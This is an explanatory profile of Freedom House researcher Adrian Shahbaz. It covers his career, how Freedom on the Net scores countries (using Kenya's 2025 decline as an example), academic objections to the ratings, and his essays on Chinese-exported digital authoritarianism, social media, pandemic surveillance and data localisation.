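# Adrian Shahbaz and internet freedom research at Freedom House

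## Education, career and colleagues

Adrian Shahbaz is a researcher on democracy and human rights online. He joined the American organisation Freedom House in 2013, became a lead author of *Freedom on the Net*, its annual report scoring countries on internet freedom, and rose to vice president for research and analysis in 2022. The National Press Foundation, an American group that trains reporters, lists appearances on the BBC, CNN and NPR and commentary in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*. The main reason to read him is the long essay that opens each edition of *Freedom on the Net*, in which the authors go beyond the scores to argue about what governments are doing and where it leads. Shahbaz wrote or co-wrote it in the years when Freedom House was building its case about "digital authoritarianism", meaning governments' use of censorship, surveillance and online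 manipulation to control their populations.

Freedom House is a non-profit with its headquarters in Washington. Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, writes that it was founded in 1941 and that its purpose is to advance democracy and human rights. It rates countries on political freedom and also campaigns for that freedom by supporting democracy activists. It uses "internet freedom" to mean how far people can get online, find and share information there, and do so without surveillance or punishment, so access alone is not enough. For example, Iranian telecommunications companies were offering "Internet Pro" packages by May 2026, during a nationwide shutdown that lasted about 88 days. The packages connected subscribers to the global internet, but they cost five times the usual price and required consent to surveillance. Kian Vesteinsson (2026) describes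 them in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of the latest edition. He also writes that Freedom House cares about internet freedom because networks strengthen democracy by letting people learn and speak more freely, even where powerful actors control other sources of information.

### Posts and titles

Shahbaz holds a master's degree from the London School of Economics. Before 2013 he worked as a researcher at the European Parliament, the UN's Department of Political Affairs and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that also monitors elections. Freedom House (2022) lists these posts without dates and the degree without a year or subject.

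His first known title at Freedom House was Research Manager for *Freedom on the Net*. His author page on openDemocracy, a British political website, lists this title but is undated. He presumably held it before 2018, because he had a more senior position by then.

The staff list for the 2018 edition gives a fair idea of what the work involved. According to Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018), the in-house research team had four members, with one editor and two people giving research assistance. The reports on individual countries came from outside: a media expert in Armenia, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, a doctoral student in Toronto for Kenya, and so on through 65 countries. For 23 of them, including China, Russia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, the analysts had asked Freedom House to keep their names out of print. A small group in the United States therefore had to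 turn the work of dozens of strangers to one another, some of them at real personal risk, into something comparable. (How the scoring does this is the subject of the next section.)

In that 2018 list, Shahbaz appears as Research Director, Technology and Democracy. Allie Funk, then a research analyst on the same team, held the same title by 2025.

Later biographies drop the word "research" from his title. Aspen Institute Romania's *Adrian Shahbaz*, an undated speaker's biography, calls him Director for Technology and Democracy, and Freedom House used nearly the same words when it promoted him in 2022. It's not clear whether the change in title was itself a promotion or just a shorter way of writing the old title. The Aspen biography does describe a job wider than research, saying he headed Freedom House's research and policy on human rights in the digital age. Freedom House's own account of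 the period says he led the creation and expansion of a programme that monitored human rights online, analysed digital threats to elections, and advocated for a free and open internet.

The second part of that programme led to Election Watch for the Digital Age, which Aspen Institute Romania credits Shahbaz with founding. The project uses data to track the risk of censorship, disinformation and violence ahead of national elections, whereas *Freedom on the Net* scores the events of a past twelve-month period. According to the project's *Acknowledgements*, Freedom House's own staff produce Election Watch, while *Freedom on the Net* relies on a network of outside experts.

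Bangladesh illustrates the case for monitoring elections separately. Vesteinsson recounts that the government routinely cut off the internet during opposition rallies and protests under Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister whom a mass uprising removed in August 2024. An annual score reflects such a shutdown months later, too late to help an election observer or a platform deciding how many moderators it needs for the week of the vote.

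Shahbaz founded Election Watch but didn't keep running it. According to *Isabel Linzer*, a profile from the non-profit American Women for International Understanding, Linzer led the project while she was a researcher at Freedom House. Funk later led both Election Watch and *Freedom on the Net*.

On 4 April 2022 Freedom House announced that Shahbaz was joining its executive team as vice president for research and analysis. Gerardo Berthin, until then director of its Latin America and Caribbean programmes, became vice president for international programmes on the same day. The new job extended Shahbaz's responsibilities well beyond internet research. He now oversaw *Freedom in the World*, the older and better-known annual report on political rights and civil liberties in nearly every country, and *Nations in Transit*, which follows democracy in the formerly communist states from Central Europe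 to Central Asia. The National Press Foundation also lists newer work on China's global influence, election integrity, media freedom, and transnational repression, in which governments silence their critics abroad. Concordia's biography *Adrian Shahbaz* (2024), current as of September 2024, describes the portfolio in much the same terms.

### Overseeing and writing

As a vice president, Shahbaz may oversee a report without writing any of it. *Freedom in the World 2026* includes him in its research and editorial team because of his office. According to the booklet's credits, Baker and Vaughan (2026) were instrumental in writing it, Shannon O'Toole and Tyler Roylance edited it, and Katie LaRoque wrote the policy recommendations. Shahbaz is listed as one of eight people who "provided valuable input", including the chief executive and the public relations director.

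The National Press Foundation lists four internet essays that Shahbaz wrote or co-wrote: *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (2018), *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), *The Pandemic's Digital Shadow* (2020) and *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* (2021). These are the texts to read for his own views, though the co-written ones may also reflect those of his co-authors.

By the middle of the 2020s other people were writing the essay. Three colleagues matter most here.

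Before joining Freedom House, Allie Funk worked on US surveillance, the Guantanamo Bay detention facility and the right to counsel at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press lists her as the head of Freedom House's technology and democracy initiative, roughly the job Shahbaz had before his promotion. Kian Vesteinsson was senior research analyst for technology and democracy in 2025, and Grant Baker was a research analyst on the same team.

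Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) credit the main essay of the 2025 edition, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, to Vesteinsson and Baker. The report's recommended citation names six editors, including Funk but not Shahbaz. Shahbaz and four other colleagues gave feedback on the summary of findings. Vesteinsson wrote the 2026 essay alone and was on the panel as its author when Freedom House launched that edition on 22 October 2026. Hendrix, who moderated, gives Vesteinsson's title as deputy director of research.

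It is hard to tell from the credits how much Shahbaz still influenced the 2025 edition. He was still the vice president responsible for research, and his feedback could have changed the text a great deal or hardly at all. It is safest to attribute the arguments to Vesteinsson and Baker, and to say that Shahbaz shares responsibility for the programme that produced the edition.

### The aid freeze and the change of leadership

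This handover overlapped with a financial crisis. In January 2025 the US government froze foreign assistance, and on 4 March it terminated a multiyear State Department grant that had helped pay for *Freedom on the Net*. Freedom House kept the project going with other money, and donors for the 2025 edition included the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google and the privacy company Proton. But the organisation laid off a large portion of its staff and ended some projects, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025).

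The losses included research staff. The 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net* thanks six former staff members as instrumental to the research. Among them, Matthew Barak had also been a research associate on *Freedom in the World*, and Maddie Masinsin had worked on Election Watch.

The *Freedom in the World* team shrank too. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) for that report list a research and editorial team of eleven, five of them editors, plus three junior fellows. The *Acknowledgements* (2026) list eight people, two of them editors, and no fellows. Only five people are on both lists: Shahbaz, O'Toole, Roylance, the research director Yana Gorokhovskaia and the senior research analyst Cathryn Grothe. Two of the three newcomers had moved from elsewhere in Freedom House, Baker from the internet team and Amy Slipowitz from a programme for political prisoners. Both had worked on *Freedom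 on the Net 2025*.

The freeze may not be the cause. Both editions of *Freedom in the World* state that no government money funded them, so the freeze didn't remove that report's own budget, and people leave jobs for many reasons. But Freedom House described its work as "severely impacted" by the freeze, and an organisation that loses a large part of its income will have trouble sparing staff for any report, whoever funds it.

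In 2026, Freedom House made its largest cut to *Freedom on the Net*, pausing coverage of 34 countries and assessing 38, down from 72 the year before. It chose the 38 to keep a range of regions, regime types and types of internet control. In its note to readers, Freedom House gives no reason for the pause but asks for donations immediately afterward.

Freedom House's leadership also changed more than once. Berthin and Annie Boyajian, the vice president for policy and advocacy, had been interim copresidents since January 2025. On 25 June Freedom House (2025) announced that the board had appointed them presidents, and Boyajian spoke of raising $10 million by the end of the year. Freedom House (2026) then appointed Jamie Fly, who had a background in national security, media freedom and democracy support, as chief executive from 2 February 2026. The announcement described Freedom House as pivoting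 toward "a private- and public-sector funding model". The leadership page still listed Berthin as president in May, but by late November it listed no president, only Fly as chief executive and Laura Rosenberger as executive vice president.

Shahbaz was still vice president for research and analysis when Fly arrived as chief executive. Freedom House's *Our Experts*, a staff page from early 2026, lists him in that role under Fly but does not include Funk. *Freedom in the World 2026*, published in March, gives him the same title.

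Freedom House's *Board & Leadership* page did not list Shahbaz on 24 May 2026 or in late November 2026. In May, Gorokhovskaia was still research director for strategy and design, but by late November Gorokhovskaia's title had become Director, Research and Analysis.

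## How Freedom on the Net scores a country

*Freedom on the Net* scores each country from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free) by adding up its points on 21 questions. Researchers use their judgement to award the points, following written guidelines.

### Choosing countries and drafting scores

The index has always covered only some countries. It began with 37 in 2011, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Report Finds Internet Freedom Under Threat* (2011), and grew to 65 by 2018 and 72 by 2025. Those 72 countries had 89% of the world's internet users, according to Vesteinsson and Baker's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025). Freedom House cut the list to 38 in 2026, and Vesteinsson said at the launch that Hendrix moderated that those countries had about 71% of users. The share of users covered fell much less than the number of countries, presumably because Freedom House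 kept most of the populous ones. But it chose the 38 for variety, so they are not a random sample of countries.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes two ways of producing the scores. Until the 2024 edition, staff recruited at least one outside researcher or organisation for each country and trained them in the method. These authors wrote a full country report and proposed a score for each question. They then attended a regional meeting, where participants criticised and adjusted the draft scores. Somebody who knows Kenya well may not know how its censorship compares with Ethiopia's, and the meetings were a way to correct for that. Finally, staff edited the reports and reviewed all the scores again, so that a 3 in one region would mean the same as a 3 in another.

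In 2025, with less money, Freedom House staff took over the country research. They reviewed each country's scores against the guidelines, consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of countries, and replaced the full reports with short summaries. That year's acknowledgements have 19 entries for named experts and organisations, plus anonymous experts from four countries. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that the 2026 edition also relied on staff-written summaries, and that outside experts were consulted on only some countries. This is a real loss, because there are now fewer outside authors who have spent months on one country and can tell the staff that they have misread it.

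### The questions and their points

The questions fall into three groups: obstacles to access (25 points), limits on content (35) and violations of user rights (40). Nearly 100 subquestions list points for researchers to consider, though not all apply to every country. Most questions concern a restriction, and a country earns points when that restriction is absent. The table shortens each question and adds Kenya's scores from the 2025 edition, which serve as the example below.

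| Question | Points available | Kenya, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Infrastructure and connection speed | 6 | 3 |
| A2. Cost, and gaps in access between groups | 3 | 1 |
| A3. Government control over connectivity, including shutdowns | 6 | 4 (was 6) |
| A4. Obstacles to a diversity of service providers | 6 | 4 |
| A5. Independence of regulators | 4 | 2 |
| **Obstacles to access** | **25** | **14 (was 16)** |
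| B1. Blocking and filtering | 6 | 4 |
| B2. Pressure to delete content | 4 | 2 |
| B3. Transparency, proportionality and appeals | 4 | 3 |
| B4. Self-censorship | 4 | 3 |
| B5. Manipulation of online information | 4 | 2 |
| B6. Economic and regulatory limits on publishing | 3 | 2 |
| B7. Diversity and reliability of information | 4 | 3 |
| B8. Freedom to organise and campaign online | 6 | 5 (was 6) |
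| **Limits on content** | **35** | **24 (was 25)** |
| C1. Legal protection of rights, and independent courts | 6 | 4 |
| C2. Laws that punish online activity | 4 | 2 |
| C3. Penalties people actually receive | 6 | 3 (was 4) |
| C4. Anonymity and encryption | 4 | 3 |
| C5. State surveillance | 6 | 2 |
| C6. Data collection by companies | 6 | 3 (was 4) |
| C7. Intimidation and violence outside the law | 5 | 1 (was 2) |
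| C8. Hacking and cyberattacks | 3 | 2 |
| **Violations of user rights** | **40** | **20 (was 23)** |
| **Total** | **100** | **58 (was 64)** |

A total of 70 or more makes a country Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free.

Freedom House aims to rate the rights that people enjoy in practice, regardless of who restricts them. A phone company that hands over customer data or a mob that attacks a blogger can therefore lower a country's score. A government can restrict some content without lowering the country's score if the restriction is necessary, proportionate, transparent and open to appeal.

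Each question is worth at most six points. A government that shuts down the internet nationwide can therefore lose at most six points for the shutdown itself, though the arrests and blocking that tend to come with a shutdown lower its score on other questions.

Most of this framework was in place soon after Shahbaz arrived. Freedom House's *FOTN 2014 Methodology and Checklist* (2014) already has 21 questions in the same three groups, with nearly 100 subpoints. The details have changed since then. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020 Methodology Questions* (2020) includes internet cafés among the places where people should have fast connections, but the current version of that question omits them. The current subquestions also mention generative AI systems.

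In 2019, Freedom House reversed the scale to match *Freedom in the World*. Before then, a higher score meant less freedom. Subtracting an old score from 100 makes it comparable with a new one. Kenya's 58 would have been a 42 in the 2018 edition, and a country with 80 points in that edition was among the least free.

### Kenya in the 2025 edition

Kenya fell from 64 to 58 on Freedom House's scale, the largest decline of the 2025 edition. Freedom House's *Kenya* explains each of the five scores that changed.

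Kenya's largest change was a two-point loss on government control over connectivity. On 25 June 2024, during protests against tax increases in that year's Finance Bill, internet connections failed for around seven hours. Telecommunications companies blamed undersea cable problems, but several technical analyses suggested that the authorities had deliberately restricted the network. According to Vesteinsson and Baker, no such restriction had been reported in Kenya before, which is consistent with the full marks it previously received on this question.

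The country lost another point under freedom to organise online for the crackdown on the protests, and one under penalties for arrests of digital activists. The arrests continued long after the protests. In May 2025 police detained Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built an online civic platform. Nobody knew where she was for several days. She then appeared in court on charges under the country's cybercrime law.

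Freedom House took a point off Kenya's score on company data because of a newspaper investigation. In October 2024 the *Daily Nation* reported that Safaricom, a major mobile provider, had given security agencies customers' call records and locations without court orders. Safaricom denied the report, pulled its advertising from the paper's owner and threatened to sue.

The last point Kenya lost was for intimidation and violence. Its national human rights commission documented 82 abductions and disappearances between June and December 2024. Online activists were among the victims, and abductions spiked in December after AI-generated pictures of President William Ruto in a coffin circulated online.

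Kenya remained Partly Free because both 64 and 58 fall in that band. It would have had to lose another 19 points to become Not Free.

The example also shows how much discretion the scorers have. Signal and Telegram showed signs of blocking for several hours during the June protests. Freedom House lists this as relevant to both connectivity and blocking, but only the connectivity score changed. Another team might reasonably have taken a point off for blocking too. Scores also depend on the dates of the coverage period. The blogger Albert Ojwang died in police custody in June 2025, days after the period ended, so his death could not affect the 2025 score.

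A six-point fall in one year is large, but Myanmar lost 14 points in the 2021 edition, after a military coup. Freedom House (2021) called Myanmar's decline the largest since the project began.

### What sixteen declines in a row mean

In the 2025 edition, Vesteinsson and Baker reported a fifteenth consecutive year of decline. Scores fell in 28 of the 72 countries and rose in 17. (Freedom House's PDF of highlights, which has the same title as the essay, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), gives 27 declines.) China and Myanmar had the lowest scores and Iceland the highest. Serbia dropped from Free to Partly Free, and Nicaragua from Partly Free to Not Free. Authorities in at least 57 countries, a record number, arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online about political, social or religious subjects.

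The 2026 edition recorded the sixteenth consecutive year of decline in global internet freedom. Vesteinsson counts 16 declines and 8 improvements among the 38 countries. Iran had the largest decline and joined China and Myanmar at the bottom of the ranking. Jordan and Nigeria also fell significantly, Nigeria because of months of internet disruption in parts of Zamfara State. Bangladesh improved most, followed by the Gambia. Georgia went from Free to Partly Free.

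The methodology has no formula for a "global decline". The term probably means that more countries lost points than gained them, each measured against its own score a year earlier. The fifteenth edition of *Freedom on the Net* reported the fifteenth consecutive decline, so the index has no period of global improvement to compare with the losses.

A count of this kind ignores population and the size of each change, so China counts the same as Estonia, and a one-point loss counts the same as Kenya's six-point loss. Because the scale stops at zero, countries near the bottom also can't fall far. Iran's score fell only 4 points, from 13 to 9, according to *فریدام هاوس* (2026), a report from the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda. Kenya's larger fall doesn't mean it had a worse year than Iran. Kenya's shutdown lasted seven hours, while Iran's lasted 88 days, during a war and after the killing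 of thousands of protesters.

A rising score can also be misleading. Bangladesh was the most improved country in 2025 even though the coverage period included an 11-day cut to mobile internet in July 2024, under the previous government. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan gained partly because their shutdowns were less extensive than the year before. Vesteinsson and Baker acknowledge this and warn that the governments behind such gains still lack the safeguards to make the improvements last.

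The cut to 38 countries also makes the results harder to interpret. About 42% of the countries covered declined in 2026, against 39% in 2025, but the comparison means little because the two years cover different sets of countries. After a smaller change in 2024, when Freedom House added two countries, it left them out of a comparison of average scores over time. Hendrix and Jahangir report that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in Free countries. The true share is probably higher, since 29% of users now live in countries without a current score, and some of those countries would surely rate as Free.

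### Objections to the ratings

Academic critics have mostly focused on Freedom House's older report, *Freedom in the World*. None of the studies discussed here tested *Freedom on the Net*. Their arguments may still apply to it, because Freedom House produces both reports using expert judgement, but that is an inference.

The most serious criticism is that the experts' standards may have drifted. Constant harshness would not affect the trend, but if scorers became harsher over time, they would record a decline even if nothing had changed. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), suspected that experts had become harsher as news coverage of democratic decline grew and they came to expect it. To test this, they looked at indicators that need little judgement. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were evading term limits no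 more often than before. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were being killed. Overall, Little and Meng found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade. They accepted that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that such counts miss, but argued that those raising the alarm should have to prove it.

Gorokhovskaia replied for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), and Shahbaz commented on her draft. She argues in part that the two sides disagree less than it seems. *Freedom in the World* also shows little change in the conduct of elections; the decline is mainly in civil liberties, most of which Little and Meng did not measure. She also shows how a simple count can mislead. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and six after, so by that count the country improved, even though independent media had to leave during that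 period.

She answers the charge of drift by pointing to the rules for changing a score. A score in *Freedom in the World* can change only if an event occurred or a gradual change reached a critical point, the change was real and not just proposed, and there is evidence of its effect. She adds that 72% of the analysts in 2022 were outside the United States, so an American media echo chamber is an unlikely explanation.

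These rules make it hard to lower a country's score on a general impression. They may not keep scores from drifting, because someone still has to decide whether an event is worth a point, and in most countries a researcher who looks harder will find more events.

Other scholars took both sides. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied that whether democracy has declined depends heavily on how one defines and measures it. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) questions whether Little and Meng's idea of objectivity suits a concept like democracy at all. But *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* concludes that Freedom House's measure tracks recent observable indicators poorly, and that the average level of democracy has either held steady or declined modestly.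 In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) describe it as common ground that some countries are going backwards.

In *Freedom on the Net*, the worry about drift seems weakest for shutdowns, where engineers can check the network data, as they did in Kenya. It is stronger for the manipulation of online information, which is hard to count and which researchers have become much better at looking for. Scores on that question have also had the most consistent global decline over 15 years, according to Vesteinsson and Baker. Freedom House has kept adapting the subquestions to new technology and tactics, which keeps the index relevant but also gives countries new ways to lose points. Gorokhovskaia's point about analysts abroad is less reassuring here since 2025, when staff took over the country research.

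Critics have also long suspected Freedom House of leniency toward American allies. The political scientist Nils Steiner tested this by comparing *Freedom in the World* with other democracy indices. He found that Freedom House rated countries close to Washington more favorably than the other indices did, most clearly during the Cold War, though a gap between two indices doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Freedom on the Net* has lowered the scores of countries friendly to the United States. Egypt, Pakistan and Turkey are among the five countries with the steepest 15-year declines, and Germany's score fell in 2025. This is only weak evidence of fairness, since a country can lose points and still have a higher score than it deserves. A proper test would need a second index of internet freedom for comparison.

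The US government paid for a substantial part of *Freedom on the Net* for years, and Freedom House (2024) lists the State Department among that edition's donors, alongside the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and Verizon. Freedom House says donors have no influence over the content. In its 2025 acknowledgements, it adds that private American donations pay for all its research on the United States. That rule protects the American score from the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't apply to the scores of America's allies and rivals.

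The American score shows little sign of favouritism. In 2011 the United States ranked second, behind Estonia. By the 2024 edition, while the State Department was still funding Freedom on the Net, its score had fallen to 76. It fell to 73 in 2025, after the grant had ended, and was still 73 in 2026, four points above the Partly Free range.

The end of the State Department grant removed one possible source of bias, but others remain. The Dutch foreign ministry still contributes. Google, another donor, runs platforms whose conduct can affect a country's score. Proton, which also donated in 2025, sells a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for getting around censorship, and countries can lose points for blocking VPNs. The general manager of Proton's VPN business sat on the panel at the 2026 launch, where Freedom House called for more funding for anticensorship tools.

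## The reports on state control of the internet, 2018 to 2022

Shahbaz wrote the opening essay of *Freedom on the Net* alone in 2018, with Funk from 2019 to 2021, and with Funk and Vesteinsson in 2022. In 2018 he blamed the decline in internet freedom on online disinformation, the unchecked collection of personal data, and governments' adoption of China's methods of control. The later essays focused more on American neglect of social media, governments that used the pandemic as a pretext, and eventually democracies whose own laws were helping to divide the internet.

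The essays rely heavily on country counts, which are separate from the 100-point scores. In *Information Isolation* (2020), an essay on censorship during the pandemic, Shahbaz and Funk explain that researchers checked 65 countries for five measures, such as website blocking and arrests. A count like this shows how widespread a practice was that year, but a government that did something once counts as much as one that did it every day.

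### How China spreads its methods

In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Shahbaz (2018) argued that a group of countries was adopting the Chinese model of extensive censorship and automated surveillance, and that Beijing was helping them. In China, a new Cybersecurity Law required companies to register users under their real names, stop banned content immediately and store Chinese users' data in the country. In the western region of Xinjiang, the authorities used facial recognition to monitor the Uighur Muslim minority.

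China spread these methods partly through training. Its officials had held seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries assessed. In November 2017, for example, China hosted a two-week course on "cyberspace management" for officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its international infrastructure programme. The visiting officials toured a company involved in systems that track negative public opinion in real time. China also held courses for the press, including a three-week seminar for senior media staff from seven Arab countries.

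Chinese companies had also installed internet and mobile network equipment in at least 38 countries. In 18 of the 65 countries assessed, firms such as Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk were combining AI with facial recognition to build systems that could identify threats to "public order". CloudWalk agreed to build a national facial recognition database for Zimbabwe. In return, Zimbabwe would send biometric data on millions of its people to China. CloudWalk would use the data to train its software to recognise darker skin tones, which would improve the product it could offer other governments.

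Shahbaz gave examples of countries that had copied Chinese laws but did not say how many there were. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Uganda and Tanzania passed restrictive cybercrime and media laws after Chinese companies and officials became more active in Africa. Shahbaz conceded that it is not always clear what happens at the seminars.

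He also described Chinese pressure on foreign companies. Three American airlines gave in to Chinese demands to list Taiwan as part of China on their websites. China's internet regulator blocked Marriott's website and booking app after the hotel company listed Taiwan and Tibet as countries in a customer survey. The regulator unblocked them after Marriott issued a statement supporting China's territorial integrity.

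Shahbaz proposed tighter export controls and sanctions on technology companies involved in human rights abuses. But he thought the best thing democracies could do was prove there was a better way to manage the internet, by dealing with disinformation and the misuse of data while respecting human rights.

### A Chinese plan or local demand?

When the report came out, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) quoted Michael Abramowitz, then Freedom House's president, as saying that China was "exporting its model of censorship and surveillance".

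Others, such as the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Sheena Greitens, doubt that a Chinese plan explains the spread and put more weight on buyers' demand and local politics. A ruler who fears protests will look for ways to watch and silence people even if Beijing offers no seminars, and if Chinese firms won't sell to him, somebody else probably will.

Freedom House's reports contain a good deal of evidence for this view. Russia began requiring popular bloggers to register as media outlets in 2014, three years before China banned some social media accounts from posting news without a permit. Shahbaz credits Russia with pioneering the tactic. Freedom House's *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019) names other suppliers of surveillance. Kazakhstan reportedly bought a $4.3 million monitoring tool from a firm linked to Russia's security service, and Israeli firms reportedly sold similar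 software to Angola and Kenya. US Army personnel trained Philippine officials who were setting up a social media monitoring unit.

This objection most weakens the claim about laws. Uganda and Tanzania acted after Chinese activity in Africa had increased, but that timing is very weak evidence of cause. Vietnam is a better example because the texts were so similar. But governments also copy laws that nobody is trying to export. *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2021) described authoritarian governments imitating a German law on social media, and Germany surely had no plan to help them censor.

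The training figure is good evidence that China was courting officials and journalists in more than half the countries assessed, but not that they applied what they heard. The Philippines sent journalists and media officials to China in May 2018 and lost its Free status in that year's edition, but Shahbaz attributed the downgrade to online manipulation and cyberattacks. Philippine politicians had already pioneered their own disinformation tactics in the 2016 elections.

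The sales figures are the strongest evidence because they record what Chinese firms supplied, regardless of anyone's motives. I would give less weight to the figure for ordinary network equipment, since it has many uses and Huawei was also building public Wi-Fi in Mexico. The count of 18 countries with AI surveillance is much closer to what Shahbaz was worried about. Local demand may explain why Zimbabwe wanted a facial recognition system, but a willing supplier still affects how soon it gets one.

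The objection doesn't apply to Beijing's pressure on airlines and hotels, since no foreign buyer asked for that. But that pressure is evidence that China polices what foreign companies say about it, which is a narrower claim than saying it exports a system of government control.

The disagreement matters for policy because, if demand drives the trade, sanctions on Chinese firms will send some of their customers to Russian or Israeli suppliers. Shahbaz's preferred remedy, a more attractive democratic model, might reduce demand, but it is the vaguest of his proposals. In 2019 Freedom House widened its approach to supply by asking the United States to restrict exports of monitoring tools to countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free or Not Free, and asking democracies to restrict programmes that train those countries' officials to use them.

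### Social media and the pandemic

Shahbaz and Funk (2019), in the essay that opens *The Crisis of Social Media*, turned to platforms based in the United States. They argued that social media had become a tool for manipulating elections and monitoring citizens, and called this "in large part a product of American neglect". Political leaders in 38 of 65 countries covertly employed people to shape opinion online. Domestic actors interfered online in 26 of the 30 countries that held elections or referendums during the coverage period.

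In Brazil's 2018 election, for example, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right candidate who won, used software to collect phone numbers from Facebook and automatically added people to WhatsApp groups by location, gender or income. The groups' administrators then filled them with misleading posts about his main opponent. Some groups averaged more than 1,000 posts a day.

At least 40 of the 65 countries had advanced programmes for monitoring social media. The software collects posts in bulk, maps who is connected to whom and estimates the attitude behind a message. The Chinese firm Semptian charged between $1.5 million and $2.5 million to monitor a population of five million, or 30 to 50 cents a person. Freedom House cited estimates that tools for analysing language are 70 to 80% accurate, and warned that mistakes could put innocent people on watch lists.

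Freedom House also claimed that nearly three billion people were "being monitored" because they lived in those 40 countries. Living in a country with a monitoring programme puts a person at risk of surveillance, but it doesn't mean they are monitored. In one British case the report describes, London police monitored nearly 9,000 activists, a tiny part of the population.

Shahbaz and Funk wanted the United States to lead in regulating the platforms. In a statement carried by American Security Today's *Is Your Social Media Being Watched?*, Shahbaz said it had to do so because the platforms were mainly American. The report's recommendations included disclosing who pays for political advertisements, passing a federal privacy law and strictly limiting government monitoring of social media.

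In the next essay, *The Pandemic's Digital Shadow*, Shahbaz and Funk (2020) argued that governments were using the pandemic to censor critics and to introduce surveillance that people had once considered too intrusive. Governments in at least 28 of 65 countries blocked websites or forced people or companies to delete content about COVID-19. In at least 45, authorities arrested or charged people for what they said about it online.

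Apps for contact tracing or quarantine were even more common. In *False Panacea*, Shahbaz and Funk (2020) counted them in at least 54 of the 65 countries. The apps differed widely. Bahrain's sent people's locations to a government server and came with an electronic wristband, and those who didn't comply risked at least three months in prison. Estonia was introducing an app with a more private design. Shahbaz and Funk considered such designs promising but not free of risk.

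They worried most that emergency powers would outlast the emergency, as such powers had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. VOA (2020), the US international broadcaster, quoted a statement by Shahbaz that technologies and laws adopted in a crisis "tend to stick around". He also connected the pandemic to his argument about China, describing "the normalization of the sort of digital authoritarianism" that Beijing had long wanted to make mainstream, in an article circulated by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. This version of his argument is easier to reconcile with the view that local demand matters most, because methods can become normal without instruction from China.

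The prediction about emergency powers proved partly right in its first year. In January 2021 Singapore confirmed that law enforcement had obtained data from its contact-tracing app, and after a public outcry it limited such access to investigations of certain crimes. But Armenia stopped collecting phone records for contact tracing and destroyed the devices that stored them. *False Panacea* was too strong in its warning that pandemic surveillance systems would be "remarkably difficult, if not impossible, to decommission".

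The 2020 essay also described a race toward "cyber sovereignty", the claim that each state may control the internet within its borders as it sees fit. China and Russia had long promoted the idea, but Shahbaz and Funk thought democracies were now lending it legitimacy, for instance by banning Chinese apps, as the United States and India had. They proposed strengthening the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, civil society and governments agree on common rules for the internet, and giving civil society a larger role. They admitted this wouldn't stop China or Russia, but hoped it might restrain other governments.

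### Telling protection from control

Cyber sovereignty often takes the form of data localisation, a legal duty to store people's data inside the country. Shahbaz, Funk and Andrea Hackl examined it in a separate 2020 report, *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty?* Governments often present localisation as a way to protect privacy, but Shahbaz argued in 2018 that it makes little difference to a foreign hacker whether Indians' data is in Bangalore or Boston.

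Data localisation makes it easier for police to obtain user data. The law of a platform's home country often forbids it to give such data to foreign officials, but a government can get around this by making the company keep the data on local servers. The company is even less able to refuse requests if it must also appoint local staff whom the authorities can prosecute. Localisation removes a legal protection for users, which matters most in countries where the courts are weak.

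Shahbaz and Funk found in 2021 that 48 of 70 countries had pursued new rules for technology companies over the previous year. At least 24 had acted on online content, 38 on user data and 21 on competition, some on more than one. Shahbaz and Funk accepted that companies had failed to regulate themselves and that some of the new rules were justified, but argued that most forced companies to do the state's work without giving users greater rights. In Freedom House's press release, Shahbaz said that, given the examples so far, "you can hardly blame people for being skeptical" that regulation would protect them.

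Similar questions about what makes a good rule recur across the reports, though never as a checklist. Does the law define the banned content clearly? Must a court approve an order? Can users find out why a company removed their post, and appeal? Does the law restrain the state as well as the company? Shahbaz and Funk (2021) wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that a good data law should give people control over their information, guard against government surveillance and protect encryption.

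India's 2021 rules for social media companies do some of what Freedom House's researchers want. They protect users by requiring platforms with at least five million users to notify people whose content they remove, explain the decision and offer an appeal.

But India's rules protect users from companies much better than from the government. A platform has 36 hours to obey a takedown order from a court or government agency. If it doesn't, its local compliance officer can face up to seven years in prison. Indian law also bans vaguely defined content, such as speech that undermines "decency" or public order. In cases involving matters such as security or public order, a large messaging service must identify the first person to send a message if the government or a court requests it. To do this, the service would effectively have to dismantle end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the service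 itself from reading messages. WhatsApp sued to stop the rules in May 2021.

The authors concluded that the rules would make companies less willing to resist censorship, and recent events supported this conclusion. That February, during farmers' protests, Twitter had reversed its initial decision to comply fully with an order to remove the accounts of journalists and activists. Over the following months it faced police inquiries, a visit to its offices and threats of criminal charges against its employees.

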